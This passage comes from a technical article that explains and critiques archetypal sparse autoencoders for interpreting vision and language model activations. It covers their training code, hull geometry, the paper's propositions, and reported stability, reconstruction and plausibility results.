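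Multiplying W by C adds about 94 billion multiplications to each training step, whatever the batch size. That is as many as decoding a batch of 32,000 activations with every coefficient included. After training, one can compute D a final time and discard W, C and Λ, so the finished SAE is no larger or slower than an ordinary one.

### The training code, step by step

Fel and colleagues print the code for the dictionary in an appendix. Before training, it sets up three matrices:

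1. It stores C as a fixed matrix that gradient descent cannot change.
2. It sets W to the identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Atom 1 therefore starts as centroid 1, atom 2 as centroid 2, and so on. With 3,840 atoms, the other 28,160 centroids start with no weight in any atom.
3. It sets Λ to zero, so there are no corrections at the start.

Whenever the SAE reconstructs a batch, the code then does the following:

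1. It applies a ReLU to W, which replaces negative weights with zero.
2. It divides each row of W by its sum, so that the row sums to one again.
3. It measures the length of each row of Λ. If a row is longer than δ, it shrinks the row to length δ without changing its direction.
4. It computes D = WC + Λ and returns the reconstruction ZD.

The training program then uses the gradient of the error to update the encoder, W and Λ. This update can make weights negative or corrections too long, but the program fixes them in the next pass before using them.

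Although W starts as the identity, each atom can still mix in other centroids. The repairs to W happen outside the gradient calculation, so a weight of zero still receives a gradient and can grow. If the ReLU were part of that calculation, PyTorch, the library used here, would give a zero weight no gradient, and atoms could never mix in other centroids. The gradient for the weight of centroid j in atom i is the dot product of centroid j with the gradient for atom i. A centroid's weight therefore increases before normalization if adding a little of that centroid to the atom would reduce the error.

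Because W starts as the identity, two runs with the same C begin with the same dictionary, which is why Brzozowski and Chung later questioned the stability results. For the same reason, the printed code needs at least as many centroids as atoms. With fewer, some rows of the starting W would contain only zeros, and dividing such a row by its sum would give 0/0.

The ReLU and division don't always produce the nearest allowed weights, although Fel and colleagues describe them as a projection onto the set of allowed weights. For the weights 0.7, 0.5 and −0.1, the code gives 0.583, 0.417 and 0, while the nearest allowed weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. An exact projection often sets small positive weights to zero, which division can't do. The code may therefore leave atoms with more small contributions from distant centroids than an exact projection would.

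The main text and the code also differ on δ. The main text gives the bound as ‖Λ‖² ≤ δ, which appears to apply to the whole matrix, while the code limits each row to length δ. With δ = 1 and 3,840 atoms, the whole-matrix bound would allow corrections of only about 0.016 if all were equally long, but the code allows each to have length 1. Brzozowski and Chung also state the bound per row, and the figures for δ below follow the code.

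### One training step by hand

Suppose there are three centroids in two dimensions, c₁ = (2, 0), c₂ = (0, 2) and c₃ = (−2, −1), and δ is 0.1. The first atom starts with the weights (1, 0, 0) and no correction, so it equals c₁. To reconstruct the activation (2, 1), the encoder gives this atom a coefficient of 1 and every other atom a coefficient of 0. The reconstruction is (2, 0) and the squared error is 1.

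The gradient of the error with respect to the atom is twice the coefficient times the reconstruction minus the activation, which is (0, −2). Its dot products with the three centroids are 0, −4 and 2, and these are the gradients for the three weights. The gradient for the correction is the same as for the atom, (0, −2). With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent and the repairs that follow give:

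| | Weights | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| After the gradient step | (1, 0.4, −0.2) | (0, 0.2) |
| After the ReLU | (1, 0.4, 0) | (0, 0.2) |
| After rescaling | (0.714, 0.286, 0) | (0, 0.1) |

The weights produce the average (1.43, 0.57), and the correction moves the atom to (1.43, 0.67). With the coefficient still at 1, the squared error falls from 1 to 0.43.

Most of the remaining error comes from the atom's length. If the encoder raises the coefficient to about 1.42, the error falls to 0.003, because the atom points in almost the same direction as the activation.

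The correction Λ reached its limit in a single step, while the weights could still change. Λ receives the same gradient as a free decoder would, so each atom behaves like an ordinary SAE atom inside a small ball of radius δ. The weights determine where in the hull that ball is centred.

### What the released library adds

The Kempner Institute at Harvard, where several of the authors work, publishes the method in a code library called Overcomplete. According to the library's documentation page, *Relaxed Archetypal Dictionary*, a user creates the archetypal dictionary, assigns it to an existing SAE and trains as usual. When the SAE switches to evaluation mode after training, the library combines all the parts into one ordinary dictionary.

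Unlike the published formula, the library by default also learns a positive number that multiplies the whole dictionary. The atoms can therefore leave the convex hull, although without the correction they stay in the conic hull. The difference is fairly minor, because doubling every atom and halving every coefficient gives the same reconstruction, and multiplying an atom by a positive number doesn't change its direction, so cosine similarities stay the same. The main benefit of the multiplier is that the encoder doesn't have to produce very large or very small coefficients.

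Kempner Institute's *Archetypal Sparse Autoencoders (TopK & Jump)* documents ready-made versions with TopK and JumpReLU encoders. It sets δ to 1.0 by default for both and recommends supplying reasonably diverse candidate points, such as k-means centroids. Its example has 2,000 points for 10,000 atoms, far fewer per atom than in the paper, so the library presumably handles the rows that start empty in a way the printed code does not. With so few points, the atoms are also limited to a much smaller set of averages.

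### Do free atoms drift away from the data?

Fel and colleagues offer an explanation of why ordinary SAEs are unstable, based on how gradient descent updates the dictionary. The total squared error is ‖A − ZD‖². If the codes stay fixed, a step of gradient descent moves D in the direction:

ZᵀA − ZᵀZD

They call ZᵀA the data-anchored term. Its row for a given atom is the sum of all activations, each weighted by its coefficient for that atom. The coefficients are non-negative, so this term pulls the atom toward the conic hull of the data. They call ZᵀZD the out-of-data term because it depends on the current dictionary and hence on the random starting point. They argue that if this term dominates, it could push atoms away from the data and make the result depend on the seed. Their blog post describes the atoms of an ordinary SAE as "floating" directions.

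The following check is not in their paper. The reconstruction of the data is ZD, so the out-of-data term is Zᵀ times the reconstructions, just as the data-anchored term is Zᵀ times the activations. The update is therefore Zᵀ(A − ZD), a weighted sum of the reconstruction errors. When the SAE reconstructs the data well, the two terms nearly cancel. At a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, they are exactly equal, and neither can dominate:

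ZᵀZD = ZᵀA

If ZᵀZ is invertible, the dictionary is then:

D = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀA

This is a matrix of weights times the data, just like D = WA. The free atoms are linear combinations of activations too. The difference is that the weights in (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀ can be negative and need not sum to one. (Requiring every atom to have length one, as Fel and colleagues do in this argument, adds a number to each diagonal entry of ZᵀZ. As long as the result is invertible, the atoms are still linear combinations of activations.)

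The formula is the update step of the method of optimal directions, a long-established dictionary learning algorithm that alternates between finding codes and recomputing the dictionary. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) says this method takes a lot of computation because each step inverts a matrix. SAEs avoid the inversion by using gradient descent.

The initial dictionary doesn't appear in the formula. With fixed codes and a small enough learning rate, gradient descent reaches the same D from any starting point, because the out-of-data term removes the starting point's influence. There are exceptions when ZᵀZ is not invertible. A dead atom has a coefficient of zero for every activation, so both of its terms are zero and it stays at the initial value set by the seed. If two atoms always have coefficients in the same proportion, the data determine only one combination of them, and the rest depends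 on the initial dictionary.

The seed can affect the other atoms only through the codes. Different initial weights lead the encoder to use different atoms for the same activation, and the dictionary then adapts to those codes. This could still produce very different dictionaries, but because the encoder and decoder are trained jointly, not because of one term in the decoder's gradient. An archetypal SAE also trains its encoder from random initial weights, so its constraint doesn't remove this source of disagreement.

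Negative weights are not necessarily a sign of drift. Take two activations, x₁ = (3, 1) for a rabbit's ear and x₂ = (3, 2) for the same ear in shadow. Suppose the encoder uses only atom 1 for x₁, and both atoms for x₂, always with a coefficient of 1. The formula then gives:

D₁ = x₁ = (3, 1)

D₂ = x₂ − x₁ = (0, 1)

Atom 2 represents the shadow alone. It lies outside both the convex hull and the conic hull of the two activations, yet the data and codes determine it completely. An A-SAE cannot subtract one activation from another, so it could not learn this atom from these data. It could still reconstruct both activations perfectly by using each one as an atom, but those atoms would represent the ear and the ear in shadow, and neither would represent the shadow alone.

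The derivation assumes fixed codes and fully converged training. In a real run the codes keep changing, and the out-of-data term could have more influence early on. Fel and colleagues present their argument only as a possible explanation, and it doesn't show that free atoms lose their connection to the data. The archetypal constraint prevents atoms from combining activations with negative weights, and experiments are needed to test whether that makes separate runs agree more.

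## Which atoms the hull constraint allows and which it excludes

The ban on negative weights can exclude most directions or none, depending on where the data lie relative to the origin. Unless a paper is named, the proofs and examples below are original calculations from the method's definitions, not published results.

### Data far from the origin

The convex hull of the four activations (3, 1), (3, −1), (4, 0) and (2, 0) is a diamond to the right of the origin. Seen from the origin, it extends from 18.4° below the horizontal axis, at (3, −1), to 18.4° above it, at (3, 1), and every A-SAE atom must point within that range. No atom can point in the vertical direction (0, 1), even though the first two activations differ only in that direction. The vector (0, 1) is half of (3, 1) minus half of (3, −1), and a convex combination cannot have negative weights.

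The two extreme directions in this hull have a cosine of 0.8, so any two dictionaries drawn from it have a stability score of at least 0.8. Even if one run put all its atoms at the top of the diamond and the other put them all at the bottom, the two dictionaries would still appear to agree fairly well.

Subtracting the mean, (3, 0), changes the activations to (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the diamond surrounds the origin. An atom can then point in any direction, and only its length is limited, to 1 along the axes and 0.71 along the diagonals. The hull constraint also no longer puts a lower bound on the stability score.

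Real activations are less extreme than the diamond. Brzozowski and Chung measured the average cosine between pairs of k-means centroids before and after centering:

| | Before centering | After centering |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.298 | −0.001 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 6 | 0.362 | 0.002 |

The paper describes the uncentred centroids as lying in a narrow cone around the mean, which is a bit strong for individual centroids, since a cosine of 0.298 is an angle of about 73°. But atoms can be mixtures of centroids, and mixtures point in much more similar directions. If all centroids have the same length and every pair has a cosine of 0.298, two atoms that each average ten centroids, with none in common, have a cosine of 0.81. If the cosine between centroids were zero, the cosine between these atoms would also be zero.

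The uncentred hull excludes the origin exactly when there is a single direction in which every centroid has a positive component. The measured pairwise averages aren't enough to determine whether such a direction exists.

### Why centering opens every direction

The diamond is not a special case. Suppose k-means has divided n activations into r clusters, with nⱼ activations in cluster j and centroid cⱼ. Since cⱼ is the mean of its cluster, nⱼcⱼ is the sum of the activations in it. Adding up all the clusters and dividing by n gives the mean of the whole dataset, μ:

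w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wᵣcᵣ = μ, where wⱼ = nⱼ/n

The weights wⱼ are positive and sum to one, so μ lies in the hull of the centroids. After centering, μ is zero, so the origin lies in the hull.

To reach a given direction v, first write v as a combination of centroids with any coefficients, including negative ones:

v = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aᵣcᵣ

This is possible as long as the centroids span the space, which 32,000 centroids in 768 dimensions will do unless the data themselves are confined to fewer dimensions. The weighted sum of the centroids is now zero, so adding t times that sum changes nothing:

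v = (a₁ + tw₁)c₁ + (a₂ + tw₂)c₂ + … + (aᵣ + twᵣ)cᵣ

When t is large enough, all the coefficients are nonnegative. Dividing them by their total makes them sum to one, so the result is an allowed atom that points in the direction v.

For example, suppose half of the data has the centroid (1, 0), a quarter has (−1, 1) and a quarter has (−1, −1). The direction (−1, 0) is the opposite of the first centroid, so its coefficients are −1, 0 and 0. Adding twice the cluster shares (1, 0.5 and 0.5) gives 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the average of the second and third centroids is (−1, 0).

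An A-SAE on centred data can therefore point its atoms in the same directions as an ordinary SAE. If A-SAE runs agree with each other more than ordinary runs do, the explanation must involve the atoms' lengths, how training moves them or where they start, because the hull still allows the directions on which ordinary runs disagree.

### What a limit on length still does

Let v have length one. An atom of length ℓ in the direction v is a weighted average of centroids, so ℓ is the same weighted average of the dot products cⱼ · v. An average can't exceed its largest term:

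ℓ ≤ the largest cⱼ · v

An atom can therefore be long only in directions close to some centroid. If 32,000 centroids pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest one to a typical direction would have a cosine of about 0.15 with it. An atom in that direction could then be at most about 15% as long as the longest centroid. Real centroids are not random, so atoms can often be longer than this in directions that matter in the data.

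With a plain ReLU encoder, a short atom is no obstacle, because a larger coefficient makes up for it. (An L1 penalty would spoil this, because it charges for the size of the coefficient, and short atoms need large ones.)

A TopK encoder is different because it ranks the atoms by their coefficients. Suppose atom 1 is (0.1, 0), atom 2 is (0, 1) and K = 1. The activation (0.2, 1) lies mostly along atom 2, but reconstructing it exactly takes coefficients of 2 for atom 1 and 1 for atom 2. TopK therefore keeps atom 1, which leaves a squared error of 1, whereas keeping atom 2 would have left 0.04. If both atoms had length one, the coefficients would be 0.2 and 1, and TopK would keep atom 2.

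The encoder can learn to give atom 1 smaller coefficients, but then it reconstructs too little of that direction when it selects the atom. The same coefficient is used for both ranking and reconstruction, and it can't work well for both when atoms differ in length. So the length limit can change which atoms a TopK archetypal SAE uses, even when the hull constraint allows every direction.

The library multiplies the whole dictionary by one learned number, which doesn't change the ratios between the atoms' lengths. The ranking problem therefore remains unless some other step makes the lengths equal. The Kempner Institute's documentation describes this number as the radius of a ball on which all the atoms lie, which would also require equal lengths.

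### Concepts that never occur alone

Suppose two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), always appear together, each with a strength from 1 to 2. The activations fill the square with corners (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2). Atoms must lie in this square, so neither feature can be an atom at any scale. The allowed atom closest in direction to the first feature is (2, 1), with a cosine of 2/√5, or about 0.89. By symmetry, the closest to the second feature is (1, 2), with the same cosine.

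The problem would not show up in the reconstruction error. With K = 2, the atoms (2, 1) and (1, 2) reproduce any activation (s, t) exactly, using the coefficients (2s − t)/3 and (2t − s)/3, which are never negative here. But each coefficient depends on both features, and raising the first atom's coefficient by 1 to amplify the first feature would add two units of that feature and one of the other.

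The hull constraint excludes the two pure features, which are the correct atoms. An ordinary SAE could learn them, but these data don't guarantee that it will, because any two atoms whose non-negative combinations cover the square give zero error.

Centering the data shifts the square in this example so that it extends from −0.5 to 0.5 in both directions and contains (0.5, 0), a pure multiple of the first feature. This atom represents an above-average amount of the feature. Because codes can't be negative, the dictionary needs a second atom, (−0.5, 0), to represent a below-average amount.

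In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a study of an archetypal dictionary for DINOv2, Fel and Wang (2025) report pairs of atoms that point in opposite directions and form signed axes. A convex hull can contain two exactly opposite atoms only if it also contains the origin, because the origin is a weighted average of the two. So if a dictionary has such a pair, either the hull of its candidate points contains the origin or the correction Λ has moved at least one of the atoms outside the hull.

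Centering doesn't help if the two features always have equal strength. All the activations then lie on one diagonal line, before and after centering, and no average of them has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with either feature. This limit comes from the data rather than the archetypal method, since the activations contain no information that could separate the two features.

A feature that never occurs alone is also less of a problem if its company varies. Suppose a feature always appears with exactly one of m others, each equally often, all perpendicular and equally strong. Averaging over the m combinations keeps the feature at full strength and reduces each companion to 1/m. The cosine between this average and the pure feature is 1/√(1 + 1/m):

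| Number of possible companions | Cosine with the pure feature |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.995 |

What never averages out is whatever accompanies the feature every time, such as a large mean that all activations share.

### Parents and children

Concepts in a hierarchy are a natural example of features that occur together. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study feature absorption, in which an SAE represents several related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, by one shared direction for fruit. In their model, each child concept is the parent direction plus a residual of length α unique to that child. An activation is the sum of the k active children, out of K in the family.

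They then add a penalty λ to the squared error for every atom in use. One parent atom gives a lower total than k child atoms once λ reaches α²k/(k − 1). For archetypal SAEs, they argue that this threshold is multiplied by 1 − k/K, because an atom in the hull picks up the residuals of other children and can't be a pure child. In a family of four with two active, the threshold is half as high, so absorption begins at a smaller λ.

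Zhang and colleagues call this a heuristic, and their own generator doesn't always satisfy its assumption. It activates each child independently with probability 0.3, so in a family of eight, a given child is active alone in 0.3 × 0.7⁷, or 2.5%, of samples. That is roughly 490 of the 20,000 samples they drew for each setting. Each of those samples is the pure child, which therefore lies in the hull of the data. Zhang and colleagues report that synthetic tests confirmed a lower threshold for archetypal SAEs. For families of this size, a lack of pure children in the data can't explain the lower threshold, though averaging the data into candidate points could have a similar effect.

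They also report that an archetypal SAE trained on Pythia-160M collapsed. Within each family of words, the same atom had the largest coefficient for every member. That fits their heuristic, but it would fit uncentred data equally well, since an atom close to the shared mean can then dominate on almost any token. The measure is also doubtful, because in an ordinary SAE on the same model its correlation with the predicted threshold was +0.41, while their preregistered test required −0.6 or lower. They traced this result largely to family size.

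### Averaging into centroids shrinks the hull

With uncentred data, the smaller hull of the centroids excludes some directions that the hull of the full data allows. If k-means divides the four activations of the first example into two clusters, one of the two equally good best solutions pairs (3, 1) with (4, 0) and (3, −1) with (2, 0), and the other is its mirror image. The centroids of the first solution are (3.5, 0.5) and (2.5, −0.5), at angles of 8.1° and −11.3°, whereas the full data allowed angles up to 18.4° on either side. The activation (3, 1) lies outside the conic hull of these centroids, so no code can reproduce it exactly.

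With centred data, averaging mainly shortens atoms, especially those for rare concepts. Suppose a cluster contains 7,800 activations, about the average for DINOv2, and 78 of them contain a feature with a strength of 5 that occurs nowhere else and is perpendicular to everything else in the data. The centroid contains this feature with a strength of only 0.05. By the rule above, an atom that points purely along the feature can't be longer than 0.05, so it would need a coefficient of at least 100 to restore the original strength. If atoms were averages of the activations themselves instead of the centroids, this atom could be up to 100 times as long.

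### The geometric meaning of δ

The correction Λ lets each atom lie anywhere within a distance δ of the hull. If the atom's averaged part WC has length R, and R is greater than δ, the correction can turn it by at most arcsin(δ/R), an angle that shrinks as R grows.

Fel and colleagues tested δ at 0.01, 0.1 and 1. If they standardized the data as they state, each coordinate has a variance of one, and a typical activation's length is the square root of the number of dimensions. That is 27.7 for DINOv2 and 45.3 for ConvNeXt. The largest possible turns for atoms of various lengths are:

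| Length of the averaged part | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2, as for (3, 1) | 0.18° | 1.8° | 18.4° |
| 27.7 | 0.02° | 0.21° | 2.1° |
| 45.3 | 0.01° | 0.13° | 1.3° |

The same δ thus constrains one model more loosely than another, so a value of δ means little without the scale of the activations. In the uncentred diamond, δ = 1 doubles the range of allowed directions from 18.4° to 36.9° on either side. Allowing every direction would require a δ greater than 2, the distance from the origin to the nearest point of the hull. With only the two centroids as candidates, a δ of about 0.63 is enough to recover the direction of (3, 1).

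The table covers atoms whose averaged part is as long as an activation, but the averaged part can be much shorter. On centred data, it is zero when each centroid is weighted by its cluster's share of the data. The atom then equals its correction, which can be any vector of length up to δ.

With the default δ of 1, every vector of length one is an allowed atom. Ordinary SAEs usually keep their atoms at length one, so the constraint excludes nothing they could learn. This applies to the training runs on Pythia-160M in which Brzozowski and Chung centred the activations and set δ to 1.

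Even when the constraint forbids no dictionaries, it may still make training more likely to produce some than others. Each row of W starts with all its weight on one centroid, and training would have to spread that weight over thousands of others to bring the average to zero.

Brzozowski and Chung also write that δ keeps the final distance between two runs below 2δ, but this holds only if both runs end with the same averages WC. If the weights differ, the distance between two atoms can be as large as the hull's width plus 2δ.

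### What the published propositions establish

In an appendix, Fel and colleagues prove four propositions about dictionaries without the correction Λ. All four are mathematically correct, but they support the method less than the accompanying text suggests.

Atoms lie in the convex hull of the data, and reconstructions lie in the conic hull. Once the data are centered, the conic hull is the whole subspace they span, so the constraint on reconstructions excludes nothing. According to the proposition, replacing the data with candidate points loses no representational power if the candidates include the extreme points of the data. Fel and colleagues used K-means centroids as candidates, which generally don't include the extreme points, so this result doesn't cover the method as they ran it.

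**Stability.** Let A and A′ be two datasets that differ by at most ε, and let D and D′ be archetypal dictionaries with k atoms built from them. The distance between the dictionaries then satisfies:

‖D − D′‖ ≤ √k ε + 2√k min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖)

Here ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. If the two datasets are identical, ε is zero and the first term vanishes, leaving a bound of 2√k ‖A‖, which grows with the size of the dataset. For 250 million standardized DINOv2 activations and 3,840 atoms, the bound is about 54 million.

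A much tighter bound follows from the lengths alone. If no activation is longer than 100, no atom is either, so two atoms differ by at most 200 and two dictionaries by at most about 12,400. Even within this bound, the dictionaries could disagree completely. The second term of the looser bound is so large because the proof covers any allowed weights W and W′. If the weights were the same, only the first term would remain, but whether two training runs find similar weights is the question.

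Free dictionaries also have a simple bound if their atoms have length one, as the same appendix assumes for ordinary SAEs, although Fel and colleagues say there is "no comparably simple bound" for them. Two vectors of length one differ by at most 2, so two dictionaries of k such atoms differ by at most 2√k, or about 124 for 3,840 atoms. Archetypal atoms rescaled to length one have the same bound. It is too loose to rule out any pair of such dictionaries, so it gives no reason to expect either method to be more stable.

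The rank of a dictionary is the number of independent directions among its atoms. The proposition limits it to the rank of the data, which can't exceed the number of dimensions, d. Every dictionary in d dimensions has rank at most d, so the proposition adds a restriction only when the data span fewer than d dimensions. Even then, a fully converged free dictionary obeys the same limit if ZᵀZ is invertible, because its atoms are also linear combinations of activations. Fel and colleagues suggest that the limit makes the dictionary more likely to uncover higher-level concepts, but the proof doesn't show this.

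**Distance from the data.** Fel and colleagues define an atom's out-of-distribution (OOD) score as one minus its cosine with the most similar data point. A score of 0 means that the atom points the same way as some real activation. They prove that the score of atom i is at most one minus its largest weight:

OOD(Dᵢ) ≤ 1 − the largest Wᵢⱼ

The proof assumes that all data points have length one and that the points with positive weight in the atom are mutually orthogonal. The argument also works if those points have positive cosines with one another, but it fails when they point in sufficiently opposed directions. For example, the average of (0.96, 0.28) and (−0.96, 0.28) is (0, 0.28), which has a cosine of 0.28 with either point. If these are the only data, the atom's score is 0.72, above the proof's limit of 0.5. Centering makes such cases common because it brings the average cosine between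 centroids close to zero, so many pairs have negative cosines.

Even where the bound holds, it doesn't keep atoms close to the data. An equal mixture of 100 perpendicular data points has a cosine of 0.1 with each of them and a score of 0.9, while the bound allows 0.99. For a low score, most of the weight must be on one data point or on several with similar directions, and the hull constraint doesn't require either. The identity start puts all of an atom's initial weight on a single centroid, so a low score after training may be due as much to that start as to the constraint.

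## The gains and losses reported in 2025

Fel and colleagues report that replacing a TopK SAE with an RA-SAE on DINOv2 raised the stability between runs from 0.542 to 0.927, while R² fell only from 89.52% to 89.34%. These figures are the main evidence for the method. The paper's other scores are harder to interpret, and a few count against the RA-SAE.

### The experiments

The experiments cover five vision models, though no single test covers all five. DINOv2 was trained on unlabelled images and SigLIP on images with captions, while ViT, ConvNeXt and ResNet50 are image classifiers. Fel and colleagues trained every dictionary on ImageNet for 50 epochs, or passes through the dataset. This came to about 12.5 billion activations for DINOv2 and 3 billion for ConvNeXt, which divides each image into 49 patches rather than DINOv2's 196.

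Fel and colleagues compared the RA-SAE, which used a TopK encoder, with three ordinary SAEs (ReLU with an L1 penalty, TopK and JumpReLU) and two older methods, semi-NMF and convex NMF. To measure stability, they ran each setting four times, changing only the random seed. The archetypal dictionaries started from the same centroids for every seed, and the paper has no TopK baseline that also starts from the centroids.

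The published version has the same results tables as the February 2025 preprint. It adds a longer history of archetypal analysis, and the abstract in the conference proceedings says the hull constraint improves "plausibility" (agreement with a classifier's own directions) as well as stability.

### Six methods on DINOv2

In the fullest comparison, each method has a dictionary of 2,000 atoms and codes that are 90% sparse, so each activation uses about 200 atoms. The second column shows whether Fel and colleagues treat higher or lower values as better.

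| | Better if | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | JumpReLU SAE | Semi-NMF | Convex NMF | RA-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² (%) | higher | 83.94 | 89.52 | 89.92 | 67.43 | 55.48 | 89.34 |
| Dead atoms (share) | lower | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.064 | 0.031 | 0.02 |
| Stability | higher | 0.710 | 0.542 | 0.539 | 0.925 | 0.933 | 0.927 |
| Max cosine | higher | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
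| OOD score | lower | 0.451 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.430 | 0.087 | 0.060 |
| Stable rank | lower | 86.8 | 141.6 | 128.0 | 5.38 | 6.65 | 5.89 |
| Effective rank | lower | 363 | 372 | 371 | 186 | 289 | 310 |
| Coherence | lower | 0.838 | 0.728 | 0.560 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Connectivity | higher | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.243 | 0.138 | 0.159 |
| Negative interference | lower | 39.99 | 135.7 | 243 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

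The two NMF methods are stable but reconstruct poorly, while the ordinary SAEs reconstruct well but are unstable. The RA-SAE is as stable as the NMF methods and reconstructs nearly as well as the ordinary SAEs. It misses 10.66% of the variance, compared with 10.48% for TopK, and about 40 of its 2,000 atoms are dead, while TopK has no dead atoms.

Among the ordinary SAEs, the ReLU version is clearly the most stable, at 0.710, but its R² is more than five percentage points lower. The stability result agrees with Paulo and Belrose and disagrees with Song and colleagues.

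Fel and colleagues say that, as a first approximation, a stability of about 0.5 means that half the concepts survive a new run and new, perpendicular ones replace the rest. An average cannot show this, and their own example doesn't quite fit. They say the second most important concept for rabbit images in one TopK run has "no counterpart" in another, with a cosine of 0.58. That is a poor match, but the two atoms are far from perpendicular. Among 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given atom would typically have a cosine of only about 0.12.

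The max cosine is the highest cosine between any atom of one run and any atom of another. With 2,000 atoms in each run, it is the highest of four million values. It is at least 0.993 for every method, which shows only that at least one atom recurs almost exactly.

### Closeness to the data

The OOD score in the table is an average over all atoms. RA-SAE atoms have an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with their most similar activation, compared with 0.449 for TopK atoms. Fel and colleagues take this as evidence that archetypal atoms are better grounded in the data.

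However, a correct atom can be far from every activation. Suppose each activation is the sum of five equally strong, perpendicular concepts. Each concept has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.447, with any activation that contains it. A dictionary that recovered all the concepts perfectly would have an OOD score of 0.553, almost the same as TopK's. Real activations are less regular, and the match doesn't show that TopK found the right atoms. But a low score is desirable only if single concepts dominate at least some activations.

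A method can also have a high stability score without keeping its atoms close to the data. Semi-NMF lets its atoms lie anywhere, and its OOD score of 0.430 is close to the ReLU SAE's, yet its stability is 0.925. The three methods with a stability above 0.9 all have a stable rank between 5 and 7.

### One dominant direction

The stable rank of a dictionary is the total squared length of its atoms, divided by the largest part of that total that lies along any one direction:

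Stable rank = (sum of all squared singular values of D) / (largest squared singular value of D)

The stable rank ranges from 1, when all the atoms point the same way, to 768, when they spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. The RA-SAE's value of 5.89 means a single direction accounts for 1/5.89, or 17%, of the atoms' total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK.

Fel and colleagues interpret a low stable rank as a sign of organised structure, such as higher-level concepts that group lower-level ones. There may be a simpler explanation, because the effective rank fell only from 372 to 310 while the stable rank fell by a factor of 24. The effective rank estimates how many directions the dictionary uses substantially. It is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, after scaling them to sum to one.

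One dominant direction could produce this pattern. If a dictionary in 768 dimensions has 17% of its squared length along one direction and the rest spread evenly over the others, its stable rank is 5.9, but its effective rank is still about 750. The RA-SAE's atoms may therefore differ from one another about as much as TopK's do, apart from a large component that most of them share. Such a component would also raise the cosines between unrelated atoms in different runs.

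Coherence is the largest absolute cosine between two atoms in the same dictionary, and lower is better. The RA-SAE does worse than TopK, at 0.973 against 0.728. Its two most similar atoms are about 13° apart, which makes them nearly duplicates, compared with 43° for TopK. But coherence depends only on the most similar pair out of about two million, so it doesn't show whether near-duplicates are common.

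### How atoms combine

Connectivity is meant to measure how many different combinations of atoms the codes use, and Fel and colleagues associate a high value with a wide range of combinations. But their printed formula is one minus the share of atom pairs that are ever active together, so a high value means fewer combinations. By this formula, 99.8% of TopK's pairs are active together at least once, compared with 84.1% of the RA-SAE's. Dead atoms account for part of the difference, because with 2% of the atoms dead, about 4% of the pairs can never be active together. The result fits the claim that the RA-SAE's codes are more selective.

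Negative interference is high when atoms that point in partly opposite directions are often active together, so that they partly cancel. For each pair of atoms, the calculation multiplies their coefficients on each activation, sums the products, and multiplies the sum by the atoms' dot product. It then keeps only the negative results and takes the norm of the matrix they form. The score was 135.7 for TopK and 0.012 for the RA-SAE.

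The dominant direction could explain much of this fall too. If most atoms have a large component in common, few pairs have a negative dot product, so little cancellation can occur. The score also depends on the size of the coefficients, and the published definition does not correct for differences in scale between methods.

### The missing strict version

The DINOv2 table does not include the strict A-SAE (δ = 0), and the abstract's claim of reconstruction on a par with the best SAEs covers only the relaxed version. The closest substitute in the table is convex NMF, which constrains its atoms in the same way and has an R² of 55.48%. But convex NMF has no trained encoder like the A-SAE's and controls sparsity differently, so the hull constraint may explain little of its low R².

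Fel and colleagues also varied the relaxation bound δ and plotted its effect on reconstruction and stability. With enough relaxation, reconstruction became comparable to TopK's, while stability remained high. In their blog post, they say that even a small relaxation is enough. The strict version therefore reconstructs somewhat less well than TopK, but they present the sweep only as a plot and give no R² for the strict version on DINOv2. The table also omits the δ used for its RA-SAE column. In later experiments with a different setup, Brzozowski and Chung found that the constraint lowered R² even with the relaxation.

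### Agreement with a classifier's directions

An image classifier's final layer has one vector for each class. The classifier computes the dot product of the image's activation with each vector, adds any fixed offset for that class, and predicts the class with the largest result. The network certainly uses the directions of these vectors, so we might expect a good dictionary to contain them. The plausibility score finds the atom most closely aligned with each class vector and averages the alignment over all classes. A score of 1 means that every class vector has an exact match.

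On ConvNeXt, the scores depend heavily on both dictionary size and δ:

| Number of atoms | 512 | 1k | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.168 | 0.169 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.169 | 0.168 |
| A-SAE (δ = 0) | 0.217 | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.389 | 0.396 | 0.398 | 0.400 |
| RA-SAE, δ = 0.01 | 0.197 | 0.289 | 0.358 | 0.390 | 0.401 | 0.404 | 0.405 |
| RA-SAE, δ = 0.1 | 0.127 | 0.160 | 0.211 | 0.268 | 0.328 | 0.367 | 0.385 |
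| RA-SAE, δ = 1 | 0.117 | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.312 | 0.434 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

TopK's score does not improve with a larger dictionary. For comparison, a random dictionary in ConvNeXt's 2,048 dimensions would score about 0.07 with 512 atoms and 0.09 with 32,000. The RA-SAE with δ = 1 starts below TopK, overtakes it at 2,000 atoms and ends with more than three times TopK's score.

The results for the other two classifiers, at the smallest and largest sizes, are:

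| | ResNet, 512 | ResNet, 32k | ViT, 512 | ViT, 32k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.230 | 0.313 | 0.132 | 0.294 |
| A-SAE (δ = 0) | 0.592 | 0.613 | 0.208 | 0.372 |
| RA-SAE, δ = 0.01 | 0.591 | 0.614 | 0.210 | 0.382 |
| RA-SAE, δ = 0.1 | 0.578 | 0.608 | 0.228 | 0.410 |
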